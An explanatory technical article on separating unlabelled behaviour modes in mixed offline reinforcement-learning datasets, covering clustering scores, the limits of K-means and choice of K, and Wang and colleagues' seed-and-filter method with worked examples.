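# Finding Distinct Behaviour Modes in Mixed Agent Trajectories When Their Number Is Unknown

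## What are behaviour modes and mixed trajectory datasets?

A behaviour mode is a recurring way of acting that differs from others in the same recordings. Records of robots, game players and software agents often contain several modes, usually without labels to identify them. Separating the modes draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and cluster analysis, which sorts unlabelled items into groups. The task is harder when the number of modes is unknown.

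Gymnasium's *Walker2D* is a simulated two-legged robot with seven main body parts, which moves in a plane and has to walk forward. In *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained six controllers for it, using the same learning algorithm but different random seeds. Two were experts, with mean scores of about 6,500 and 6,401 per episode, two were middling (4,585 and 4,642), and two were weak (2,715 and 3,211). The team recorded all six and pooled the recordings.

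Suppose the labels are lost, so an analyst doesn't know which controller produced each recording, or even that there were six. Sorting the recordings by score wouldn't separate all six controllers, because the two experts' average scores differ by only about 1.5 per cent and the two middling controllers' by even less. Many real recordings also have no scores.

### The basic vocabulary

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment. For the walker, it is 17 numbers giving the positions and speeds of its body parts. An *action* is what the agent does next, here six numbers between −1 and 1, one for each joint motor. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may pick at random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Each of the six controllers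 is a policy.

A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence from one episode:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0),\ (s_1, a_1, r_1),\ \ldots,\ (s_k, a_k, r_k)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step, if anyone recorded it. An *offline dataset* is a fixed collection of such trajectories. Whoever learns from it cannot go back to the robot and try something new. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a widely used collection of these datasets, call the usually unknown policy that generated the data the behaviour policy. When there are several of them and no labels, the result is a *mixed dataset*, which Wang and colleagues call "multi-behavior".

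Fu and colleagues deliberately mixed equal amounts of expert and weaker data in their "medium-expert" sets to test how learning algorithms perform on a mixture. Their "medium-replay" sets contain everything an agent recorded while learning, until it reached a medium level of skill. The policy kept changing throughout, so these sets have no small, definite number of source policies to find. Researchers still test on both kinds, as in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026). Others have moved to Minari, which *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes as D4RL's actively maintained successor. Minari also includes seven datasets that people recorded.

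The simplest way to learn from such data is *behaviour cloning*: train a new policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. In the version Wang and colleagues use, training minimises the squared error, averaged over all $N$ recorded steps:

$$\text{error}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_n) - a_n \rVert^2.$$

This works well when the data have one source, but it can fail badly when they have two. Suppose that in some state one walker drives its knee motor at +0.8 and another drives it at −0.8, equally often. The single number that minimises squared error is the average, zero, so the clone leaves the knee slack, which neither walker did. Wang and colleagues give this kind of ambiguity as a reason why mixed data are poor for training, and they separate the data partly to avoid it.

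### When do two policies count as different?

Wang and colleagues settle this with a short definition. Let $\overline{\pi(s)}$ be the expected action of policy $\pi$ in state $s$, meaning the average of its possible actions weighted by their probabilities. If two policies $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ behave differently, then

$$\exists\, s \in \mathcal{S}: \quad \overline{\pi_q(s)} \neq \overline{\pi_p(s)}.$$

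Two policies are distinct if their average actions differ in at least one state. The definition uses averages because a random policy can happen to pick the same action as a different policy on any one occasion.

This requirement is very weak, because the policies need to differ in only one state. For example, two walkers with identical gaits count as two policies if they respond differently only when the torso tips far backwards. If neither walker tips that far in the recordings, no method can tell their trajectories apart. The definition also sets no minimum size for the difference, so a difference of one thousandth in one motor is enough.

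In another respect, however, the definition is too strict. If one policy always leaves a motor at zero and another chooses full forward or full reverse with equal probability, both have an average action of zero. If that holds in every state, the definition does not count them as different, even though their recordings would look nothing alike. Separating real data depends on how far, and how often, the policies differ in the states that the recordings contain.

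Policies can also differ in the states they visit, even when the definition of a mode doesn't require it. A weak walking policy, for example, falls over and so passes through states that an expert never reaches. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) reports that the simple, medium and expert policies in Minari's public data often occupy separate regions of the state space. A method can then identify the policy from the states alone, without learning how it chooses actions, which makes the benchmark easier than the problem it is meant to represent.

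### Two problems under one word

The literature uses "mode" for two different things. In one use, a mode belongs to a source policy and fills whole trajectories. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem formally. The dataset is a union of $k$ parts,

$$\mathcal{D} = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{D}_i,$$

and a different deterministic policy $\pi_i$ generated each part. The task is to work out which part each trajectory came from. The six walkers are a problem of this type, although their policies need not be deterministic. Kang and Narasimhan study it too, on the assumption that the policy stays fixed for a whole episode.

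In the other use, all the data may come from a single policy, and the modes are the different things it does within its episodes. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) defines modes as "consistent approaches or tactics to specific situations or states". Its example is Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The car can drive straight up if it has enough energy, but otherwise it must first rock backwards to gather speed. One trained policy does both, depending on the car's position and speed.

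The two problems can have quite different answers on the same data. If the Mountain Car policy starts from many positions, some episodes will be direct climbs and others will begin with a run-up, so whole trajectories fall into two kinds even though one policy produced them all. Conversely, if the six walkers' recordings are cut into short segments, the moments of stumbling may be grouped together, whichever walker stumbled. That would be a failure for an analyst who wanted six groups, but useful to one who wanted to know how walkers stumble. Kang and Narasimhan assume that behaviour does not switch between strategies within an episode, though they acknowledge that real behaviour may.

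The choice of unit also affects how behaviour patterns are counted. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes recurring patterns in 2,981 runs of AI agents operating ordinary software, and measures both the share of a run's steps that show each pattern and the share of runs in which it appears at least once. Obstacles such as failed logins took up 23 per cent of the steps in failed runs, against 4 per cent in successful ones. Abandoning the graphical interface for another tool appeared at least once in 38 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. A single run can show both patterns, so assigning each run to only one group would miss the overlap.

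The right problem to solve depends on the purpose of the separation. People cleaning training data usually want to keep or discard whole trajectories, so it makes sense for them to group trajectories by source policy. Hu and colleagues add that once the data is grouped, a few reward labels might be enough to guide learning. People trying to understand an agent often need a finer division. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) divides robot runs into segments, groups similar segments and links the groups to success or failure, so that an engineer can see where a policy goes wrong and which new demonstrations to collect.

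A third use is detecting behaviour that nobody expected. Kang and Narasimhan mention spotting a change of policy. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, had AI agents build catalogues of behaviour from six collections of agent trajectories. The catalogues included 73 to 91 per cent of the failure types in human-compiled lists, as well as patterns missing from those lists. A classifier trained on the listed types would have had no category for the missing patterns.

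### Clustering, and how to score it

*Clustering* means dividing items into groups so that the items within a group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The analyst has to decide what to compare (single actions, segments, or whole trajectories), how to measure resemblance, and what determines the number of groups. Some methods, such as K-means, take the number of groups as an input, while others use a different setting instead. *Learning from the Test* (2026) applies one of the latter, hierarchical clustering, to trajectories in which a trained agent ran into trouble. The procedure repeatedly merges the two closest groups until it reaches a distance threshold. For a single agent on the walker, even the loosest of three thresholds left hundreds of groups.

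When true labels exist, a researcher can check a method's grouping against them. The check compares which trajectories are grouped together and ignores the groups' names. For example, suppose three trajectories come from policy A and three from policy B. If a method returns the groups AA and ABBB, it has put one A trajectory in the wrong group.

The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) works on pairs. Six items make 15 pairs. The true and found groupings agree on 10 of them: 4 pairs are together in both and 6 are apart in both. The plain Rand index is therefore 10/15, or 0.67. But some agreement comes by luck. The true grouping puts 6 pairs together and the found one puts 7 together, so if someone shuffled the items at random among groups of the same sizes, the expected number together in both would be 6 × 7/15 = 2.8. By the same reasoning 9 × 8/15 = 4.8 pairs would be apart in both. Chance alone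 gives 7.6 agreements out of 15, or 0.507. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the manual page of a common software library, gives the correction:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{\max(\mathrm{RI}) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]} = \frac{0.667 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} \approx 0.32.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for a match no better than chance, and negative for one worse than chance. Misplacing one trajectory lowers the score a lot here because the example has only six.

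*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) instead measures how much the found groups $C$ reveal about the true labels $L$. Before seeing the groups, an observer faces an even choice between A and B, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. In the group AA no uncertainty remains. In ABBB 0.811 bits remain, and four of the six items are there, so the average left over is 0.541 bits. The groups have supplied 1 − 0.541 = 0.459 bits. The found grouping has an entropy (its own uncertainty) of 0.918 bits, and so

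$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, L) = \frac{2\, I(C, L)}{H(C) + H(L)} = \frac{2 \times 0.459}{0.918 + 1} \approx 0.48.$$

The same result thus scores 0.32 on one measure and 0.48 on the other. This matters for reading the research, because Wang and colleagues report ARI and Hu and colleagues report NMI, and nobody can set one figure directly beside the other. The two measures also treat bad answers differently:

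| Found grouping of AAABBB | Rand index | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, BBB (perfect) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AA, ABBB | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Six groups of one | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| One group of six | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Putting every trajectory in its own group is useless, yet it gets a higher normalized mutual information (NMI) than the nearly correct answer. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, attribute this to the mutual information itself, which reaches its maximum when every trajectory has its own group, whatever the true labels are. Dividing by the entropies lowers the score but doesn't remove the bias, and it introduces another distortion. This is a problem when the number of modes is unknown, because a method that finds far too many can still score well.

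Neither score can be computed on unlabelled data, because both compare the found groups with the true labels. This is why so much of the evidence comes from mixtures like the six walkers, whose true labels are known. Other scores, such as the silhouette coefficient, need no labels. The silhouette compares each item's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. But a good silhouette only means that the groups are compact and well separated by the chosen measure of distance, which could be because the episodes started in different places rather than because the agents behaved differently.

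Real datasets sometimes include a proxy for the mode label. Kang and Narasimhan use the driver's name in Formula 1 telemetry and the player's name in online chess. These proxies are imperfect because the same person can behave differently over time. For example, a driver may race cautiously one week and aggressively the next.

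## Why does K-means with a preset number of clusters fall short?

K-means is currently the most used and most taught clustering method, according to Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. It represents each of $K$ groups by a centre $c$, which is a point in the same space as the data, and looks for the set of centres $C$ that minimises the sum of squared errors (SSE):

$$\mathrm{SSE}(X, C) = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert^2.$$

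Each item $x$ adds its squared distance from the nearest centre to the sum of squared errors (SSE). The standard algorithm starts with guessed centres, then alternates between assigning every item to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned items. Neither step can raise the SSE, and there are only finitely many ways to assign the items, so the algorithm eventually stops. It may stop at a poor answer, because finding the best centres is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case). Analysts therefore usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest SSE.

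K-means can fail on recordings of agents because its input vectors describe the wrong thing, because the groups have shapes it handles badly, or because someone chose the wrong $K$. These problems need different remedies.

### Results when the number of policies is known

In *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning*, Wang and colleagues gave K-means the true number of policies, which removes the third problem. They used ten control tasks: five simulated locomotion tasks such as the walker, three with a simulated robotic hand (hammering a nail, opening a door, turning a pen), and two with a real three-fingered robot (pushing or lifting a cube). Each simulated dataset mixes six policies, and each real-robot dataset mixes two.

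The team tried three kinds of input. The first was single actions. The second was transitions, in which the state, the action, the next state and the reward form one long vector. The third was the average action of each whole trajectory. The scores are mean ARI values:

| Input to K-means | Locomotion (5) | Robotic hand (3) | Real robot (2) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.165 | 0.200 |
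| Transitions | 0.112 | 0.239 | 0.012 | 0.130 |
| Trajectory averages | 0.926 | 0.696 | 0.405 | 0.753 |

Knowing $K$ helped little with the first two inputs. To see why, Wang and colleagues sampled 5,000 actions from each policy and compared the distances between actions from the same policy with the distances between actions from different policies. Over all pairs, the two mean distances were almost equal, so the actions of different policies were thoroughly mixed. A difference appeared only among the closest pairs, such as the nearest 5 per cent. Each policy's actions fall especially often in a few regions of the action space, but most of them fall where other policies' actions do too.

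Adding the states lowered the score on seven of the ten tasks. For the walker, a transition vector has 41 numbers, and 34 of them describe the body's position and speed before and after the action. Two mid-stride transitions can therefore look alike even when they come from different agents, while a stride and a stumble by the same agent look different. Hu and colleagues argue more generally that K-means on raw or embedded sequences of states and actions often recovers the structure of the environment or the task rather than the policy.

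### Why averaging a trajectory helps

Wang and colleagues call the third input the *temporal-averaged action trajectory* (TAAT). For a trajectory with $T$ actions, it is

$$\overline{\tau^{\mathcal{A}}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t.$$

For the walker, averaging turns hundreds of six-number actions into one six-number vector. The law of large numbers justifies this, since the average of many independent draws approaches the true mean.

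The size of the benefit is easy to work out for one motor. Suppose policies $p$ and $q$ have mean actions $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, and each step varies around the mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the steps are independent, the average of $T$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/T$. The gap between the policies, in standard deviations of the average, is therefore

$$d = \frac{|\mu_p - \mu_q|}{\sigma / \sqrt{T}} = \sqrt{T}\,\frac{|\mu_p - \mu_q|}{\sigma}.$$

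Suppose two policies have mean actions of 0.0 and 0.2, and the noise at each step is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a single action, the policies are only 0.4 standard deviations apart, so a dividing line halfway between the means puts 42 per cent of actions on the wrong side. Averaging over 100 independent steps widens the gap to 4 standard deviations, and about 2 per cent of trajectories land on the wrong side.

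Real actions are not independent, since a leg swinging forward now will probably still be swinging forward at the next step. If each action has correlation $\rho$ with the next, and this fades geometrically over longer gaps, then $T$ steps carry about as much information as $T(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.82, 100 steps are worth about 10 independent ones. The gap is then only about 1.3 standard deviations, and 26 per cent of trajectories end up on the wrong side.

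Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption, and they tested the averaging on five tasks with fixed episode lengths. They measured how far each trajectory's average was from the overall mean action of its policy. The distance shrank as trajectories got longer but did not reach zero, which they attribute to limited trajectory length and correlated actions.

Changing targets may be another reason. In the cube-pushing task, the robot has to move the cube to a target position, and if that position changes between episodes, so does the average action. Longer episodes would not remove that variation. The real-robot datasets are also hard because their two policies were saved early and late in the same training run, so they behave somewhat alike. K-means scored 0.508 on pushing and 0.301 on lifting, even though it had only two groups to find.

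### Behaviours that cancel out

Averaging also discards all information about when the agent took each action. For example, suppose an arm sorts red and blue parts that arrive at random in equal numbers. Let $s = +1$ for a red part and $s = -1$ for a blue one. Policy A moves red parts right and blue parts left, with $a = 0.5s$. Policy B does the reverse, with $a = -0.5s$.

These policies take different actions on every part, yet both have a mean action of zero. Their TAAT vectors follow the same distribution, so no clustering method can use those vectors to tell the policies apart. Longer recordings only concentrate both sets of vectors more tightly around zero.

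K-means still fails when it also receives the states. The data then contain four points $(s, a)$: policy A produces $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, and policy B produces $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$. Grouping these points by policy puts both centres at the origin and gives an SSE of 5, whereas grouping them by colour gives an SSE of 1. With $K = 2$, K-means therefore sorts the recordings by the colour of the part, which is the kind of error that Hu and colleagues describe.

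The average of the product $s \times a$ works as a summary here because it records how the action depends on the state. It is +0.5 for every trajectory of policy A and −0.5 for every trajectory of policy B, but the analyst would have to think of it beforehand. The high scores on the locomotion tasks suggest that the differences between separately trained walkers and runners rarely cancel out so completely. The risk that they do is greater where the policies differ mainly in how they react to events.

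### Groups of unequal width

Even with a good summary vector, the squared distance in the K-means objective weights every direction and every group equally. Schubert describes K-means as a limiting case of a Gaussian mixture, a model in which each group is a bell-shaped cloud. In this limiting case, all the clouds are round and equally wide. K-means works badly when close groups have very different widths, when some directions matter more than others, or when groups are curved.

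Mixed policy data can easily have the first of these faults. Wang and colleagues note that experts may act more consistently and weak policies more randomly. Suppose an expert's trajectory averages lie tightly around 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a weak policy's lie around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If K-means starts from the true centres, it draws the boundary halfway, at 0.1, and puts 16 per cent of the weak policy's trajectories in the expert's group. The centres then shift towards the weak side, and so does the boundary. With equal numbers from each policy, K-means converges with about 23 per cent of the weak trajectories labelled expert. This is a serious error for anyone trying to extract clean expert data, and it occurs even with the correct $K$ and an ideal starting point.

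### Looking for an elbow

K-means also requires the analyst to choose $K$. Wang and colleagues review an earlier project whose researchers split transitions into 100 groups and expected each to represent a distinct behaviour. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, so getting 100 groups is not evidence that 100 behaviours exist.

The SSE alone cannot determine $K$, because an extra centre can always reduce it until every item sits on its own centre. In the *elbow method*, one plots the lowest SSE found against $K$ and looks for a bend. Up to the true number of clusters, each new centre should separate two real groups and reduce the SSE a lot. After that, new centres only split real groups, so the curve should flatten.

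A plot of SSE against $K$ can show an elbow even when the data has no groups. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line into $K$ equal slices divides the SSE by $K^2$. An SSE of 100 at $K=1$ then falls to 25, 11, 6 and 4 as $K$ goes from 2 to 5, and the curve seems to have an elbow at two or three. Schubert found similar-looking curves for toy data with clear groups and for data with none. The two axes also have unrelated units, so stretching the plot can move the apparent elbow. On a dataset with 25 groups, none of the automatic elbow-finders that Schubert tried returned 25, and their answers ranged from 3 to 38.

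Wang and colleagues ran K-means on the TAAT vectors of all ten datasets with a range of values for $K$, and no curve had a distinct elbow at the true number of policies. They suggest that overlap between the policies is the likely cause, but this can hardly explain every case. On the Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Humanoid, K-means separated the policies almost perfectly, with an ARI of 0.991, when $K$ was set to the true number, six.

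Uneven spacing could make the elbow suggest too few clusters. Suppose four equally large, very tight groups lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. The mean squared error is 25.25 with one centre, 0.25 with two and almost zero with four. The elbow is at two, because adding the second centre reduces the error far more than adding any later one. Policies of similar skill could form such close pairs, and all eight simulated datasets pair their policies by skill, as the walker dataset does.

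### Choosing K with the silhouette score

The silhouette can also guide the choice of $K$. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other items in its group and $b_i$ its mean distance to the items in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

An item with a mean distance of 1 to its own group and 4 to the nearest other group scores 0.75. An item on the border between two groups scores about 0, and one closer to another group than to its own scores below 0. The analyst runs K-means for several values of $K$, averages $s_i$ over all items for each $K$, and keeps the $K$ with the highest average.

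This procedure assumes at least two groups, since $b_i$ is undefined when there is only one. An analyst whose recordings all come from one policy will therefore still get an answer of two or more. The procedure is also biased towards compact groups, so it shares some of the limitations of K-means.

The usual silhouette average gives every item equal weight, so large groups dominate it. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, showed on synthetic data that this can mislead when group sizes are unequal. Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Composite Silhouette*, give an example with two neighbouring groups of 1,000 items and three small groups of 100, where the usual average led to two groups instead of five. Averaging within each group first, and then across groups, correctly gave five, but on another dataset it gave three groups instead of six,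 even though the six were similar in size. Using the usual average on a large collection of recordings therefore risks merging a rare behaviour with others.

Semoglou and colleagues combine the two averages. They draw 20 to 30 random subsamples, cluster each one, compute both averages, and give more weight to whichever is higher. They compared this composite with older criteria on 16 datasets, using K-means throughout. The composite matched the labelled number of groups on all 16, the ordinary silhouette on 10, and an automated elbow method on 5. The gap statistic, which compares the SSE with the value expected for random, structureless data, also matched it on 5.

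These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The team searched only within five of the true number of clusters, which someone with unlabelled recordings could not do. For datasets with two classes, the search started at two, so the right answer was also the lowest one available. Five of the ordinary silhouette's ten successes were on these datasets.

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a much larger benchmark, covering 26 criteria, 16,177 datasets and eight clustering algorithms. On the harder and more varied part of the collection, the silhouette did best, but it picked the best available grouping only 57.2 per cent of the time. The variance-ratio criterion, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, was almost level at 57.1 per cent. Yet that criterion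 found the labelled number of clusters on only 4 of Semoglou and colleagues' 16 datasets, so a criterion's ranking depends heavily on the test data.

Overlap between groups harmed the criteria's performance most, even though the new datasets had at most 10 per cent overlap by the team's measure. Simpson and colleagues also left out cases in which no candidate grouping reached an ARI of 0.6. On three of Wang and colleagues' ten tasks (the pen and the two real-robot tasks), K-means on TAAT vectors scored below 0.6 even with the correct $K$. A success rate of 57 per cent is probably optimistic for such data.

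Even the true number of policies can be the wrong setting for K-means. In the benchmark, Simpson and colleagues show a dataset with four true groups on which K-means gives a better grouping with $K = 3$ than with $K = 4$, because with four centres it divides the data in the wrong places.

*Evaluation of the number of clusters in a data set using p-values* (2026) proposes a criterion that addresses the silhouette's inability to assess a single group. It builds the criterion from multiple hypothesis tests and tries it on data with one group and on data with two. In one of its comparisons, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores statistical models, performed best under one assumption about the groups' shape and failed completely under another.

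Nobody has shown how well these newer criteria work on agent trajectories. Wang and colleagues tried only the elbow method to choose $K$. They did compute silhouettes, but to measure how well the policies separate, apparently using the true labels as groups. The mean rose from 0.035 for single actions to 0.439 for TAAT vectors. A silhouette search might well succeed on the locomotion data, where the mean was 0.683, but it would have a much weaker signal on the real robot, where the mean was only 0.161.

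### Methods that do not ask for K

*DBSCAN* defines groups by density, using a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points that the analyst chooses. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) explains that a point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point, and a point with fewer is a border point if it lies within the radius of a core point. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other join the same group, along with their border points, and the algorithm treats all other points as noise. The groups can have any shape, and their number follows from the two settings.

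Wang and colleagues applied DBSCAN to the TAAT vectors, searching a grid of 20 radii from 0.1 to 2 and 20 minimum counts from 1 to 20. DBSCAN's mean ARI was 0.216, against 0.753 for K-means with the true $K$. On the three hand tasks it was 0.018, hardly better than chance. DBSCAN scored higher than K-means on one task, lifting the cube, with 0.426 against 0.301.

The team suggests uneven density as the cause, which fits how the method works. A radius small enough to keep two tight expert groups apart may leave a weak policy's scattered trajectories as noise, while a radius large enough to hold the weak policy together may merge the experts. *SPORE* (2025) reports the same pattern on general test data. DBSCAN scored 0.99 or better on two datasets with uneven density but clear gaps between the groups, and did worse when groups of uneven density overlapped. The grid may also have been too coarse.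 Averages of motor commands can lie very close together, so even the smallest radius, 0.1, could bridge the gap between two policies.

*Unimodal Strategies in Density-Based Clustering* (2025) notes that the radius is hard to set in high-dimensional data, and that the original advice was to plot each point's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and look for an elbow.

Hierarchical clustering replaces $K$ with a cut-off, the distance at which it stops merging groups. *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2024) uses it in DDiffPG, an algorithm that trains one agent to solve a task in several ways. One test task is a maze that a simulated four-legged "ant" can cross by different routes. DDiffPG regularly collects the trajectories that reached a goal and clusters them this way.

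The distance between two trajectories comes from *dynamic time warping*, which matches up two sequences while allowing either to pause. If $d(x_i, y_j)$ is the distance between point $i$ of one sequence and point $j$ of the other, the cheapest match up to those points costs

$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

For example, the sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 describe the same movement, but the second starts one step late. Comparing them step by step gives a total difference of 3 over the first four steps. Time warping matches the 0 in the first sequence to both zeros in the second and gives a distance of 0. Unlike TAAT, it keeps the order of events, and it can compare trajectories of different lengths.

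Li and colleagues still had to choose a cut-off, which they set to 60 for three of their mazes and 50 for the fourth. The warping distance adds up over the whole path, so these values depend on the maze's scale and the length of the trajectories. For four robot-arm tasks they used a software default, 70 per cent of the distance at which the last two groups merge. The last merge always lies above that cut-off, so the default returns at least two groups even if every trajectory shows the same behaviour. This did no harm in their experiments because they had designed every task to have several solutions.

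Li and colleagues argue that different modes usually lie far apart, so a cut-off needs less careful tuning than $K$. That is plausible in a maze, where one route passes above an obstacle and another below it. But they compute distances only from the ant's position on the floor or the position of the robot's hand, and they acknowledge that different gaits may then look alike. The method would therefore be poorly suited to six walkers that all move forward at similar speeds. Including joint angles might reveal the gaits, but the analyst would then have to decide, without a maze layout as a guide, how large a difference in joint movement counts as a different behaviour.

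## How does the seed-and-filter method work?

K-means divides all the trajectories at once, so someone has to choose the number of groups beforehand. In *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning*, Wang and colleagues propose a method that separates one behaviour at a time. It finds some trajectories that probably come from a single policy (the *seed set*), trains a classifier (the *filter*) to recognise how that policy acts, removes every trajectory that matches, and repeats the process on the rest.

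```
remaining ← all trajectories
clusters  ← empty list
repeat
    draw one million random groups of six from remaining
    core ← the group with the smallest mean pairwise TAAT distance
    seed ← the trajectories nearest the centre of core
           (2–6% of the original data)
    repeat
        make artificial negative examples
        train the filter to tell seed examples from negatives
        score every trajectory in remaining
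        cut-off ← the highest-placed dip in the density of scores
        seed ← trajectories scoring above the cut-off
    until seed stops changing
    low ← number of trajectories scoring below the cut-off
    add seed to clusters and remove it from remaining
until low is very small, or the scores have no lower peak
return clusters
```

The outer loop runs once per behaviour. The inner loop took three or four passes in the team's earlier work on the same kind of filter.

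### Finding a seed

The seed search uses only the TAAT vectors, the average action of each trajectory. Trajectories from one policy tend to bunch together in that space, so the team assumes that the densest small group comes mostly from one policy. For a group $G$ of $g$ trajectories with TAAT vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_g$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D(G) = \frac{2}{g(g-1)} \sum_{p<q} \lVert x_p - x_q \rVert.$$

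A group of six has 15 pairs. The team's dataset for the HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) has 3,000 trajectories, which form about $10^{18}$ groups of six, too many to check. The method therefore draws a million groups at random and keeps the tightest.

Six trajectories are very few for training a neural network, so the method collects the trajectories nearest to the centre of the winning group until the seed holds 2 to 6 per cent of the original data, or 60 to 180 trajectories out of 3,000. The filter then works on the full record of states and actions, and the method does not use the TAAT vectors again until the next seed search.

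### Why groups of six?

A seed is useful only if it is *pure*, meaning that all its trajectories come from one policy. If policy $i$ produced a share $p_i$ of the trajectories, the chance that a random group of $g$ is pure is

$$P(\text{pure}) = \sum_i p_i^{\,g}.$$

With six equally common policies, this is $6 \times (1/6)^6 = 1/7{,}776$. A million draws should therefore contain about 129 pure groups. (The formula treats the draws as independent. Picking six different trajectories from 3,000, with 500 per policy, lowers the figure to about 125.)

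With groups of ten, the chance falls to $1/6^9$, about one in ten million, and the expected number of pure groups is 0.1, so roughly nine searches in ten would contain no pure group. The team's own test fits this calculation. They repeated the search 100 times for each of several group sizes, and the winning group was nearly always pure for sizes up to six. They chose six, the largest of these, because larger groups are more useful for the later steps.

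One of the 129 pure groups also has to be tighter than every impure group. For any two policies, the draws should include about 129 groups with five trajectories from the first and one from the second, but only 21 made up entirely of the first. The one outsider affects 5 of the group's 15 pairwise distances. If its policy's average action is far from that of the other five, the group will be too loose to be selected. If the two policies have the same distribution of TAAT vectors, mixed groups are as likely to be tight as pure ones, and making a million draws doesn't help because only 1 in 32 of the groups drawn from those two policies is pure.

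Unequal shares change the odds a great deal. Wang and colleagues also tested mixtures in which the six policies' shares were in the ratio 5:5:3:3:1:1. The commonest policies then have 5/18 of the data each and the rarest 1/18. Raised to the sixth power, that fivefold difference becomes a factor of 15,625. The table gives the expected number of pure groups per policy in a million draws, assuming that each round removes one behaviour completely, commonest first:

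| Shares still in the data | Each policy with share 5 | Each with share 3 | Each with share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:5:3:3:1:1 | 459 | 21 | 0.03 |
| 5:3:3:1:1 | 3,237 | 151 | 0.2 |
| 3:3:1:1 | – | 2,781 | 3.8 |
| 3:1:1 | – | 46,656 | 64 |
| 1:1 | – | – | 15,625 |

About 96 per cent of the pure groups in the first round come from the two most common policies, so the seed will usually come from one of those two. The rare policies have almost no chance of supplying the seed at first, but their chances improve as the method removes the more common ones. Extracting one behaviour at a time therefore lets the method find modes that a single search would miss.

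The method won't necessarily find the most common policy first, because it picks the tightest group and policies differ in how much their averages vary. A rough calculation, assuming each policy's averages form a round, six-dimensional cloud, suggests that a policy with 21 pure groups would be found before one with 459 about half the time if the rarer policy's cloud were 15 to 20 per cent narrower. A consistent expert could therefore be found before a more common but erratic beginner.

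Enlarging the seed can also bring in trajectories from other policies. In the 5:5:3:3:1:1 mixture, each rare policy has 5.6 per cent of the original data, so a 6 per cent seed for one of them would have to include another policy's trajectories if any remained.

The search could also form a candidate group from each trajectory and its five nearest neighbours, instead of drawing groups at random. For 3,000 trajectories, this means calculating about 4.5 million pairwise distances, compared with 15 million for a million random groups of six. A rare behaviour would get its candidates in the first round, although common behaviours would still have an advantage because their trajectories lie closer together.

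### The filter's origin in a robot competition

The team first built the filter to find expert demonstrations. Entrants in the Real Robot Challenge III received recordings of a three-fingered robot pushing or lifting a cube, and some datasets mixed an expert's episodes with those of weaker policies. *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) reports that behaviour cloning scored 928 on lifting when trained on expert data and 489 when trained on the mixture. Keeping only the 10 per cent of episodes with the highest rewards raised the mixed score to just 503, because the expert and the weaker policy often earned similar rewards on this task and the top tenth left too little data.

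The team instead used that top tenth as a seed, trained a classifier on it, and used the classifier to pick out the other expert episodes. A policy cloned from the selected episodes scored 917, and the entry won the competition with some further data processing.

*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into a method called PUBC and tests it on the same robot and on simulated walkers. PUBC needs a much smaller seed, 0.4 per cent of the data, but somebody still has to supply it, for example by choosing the highest-scoring episodes. The 2024 clustering method instead finds its seeds with the density search, which needs no rewards, and runs the filter repeatedly to collect every behaviour, not only the expert's.

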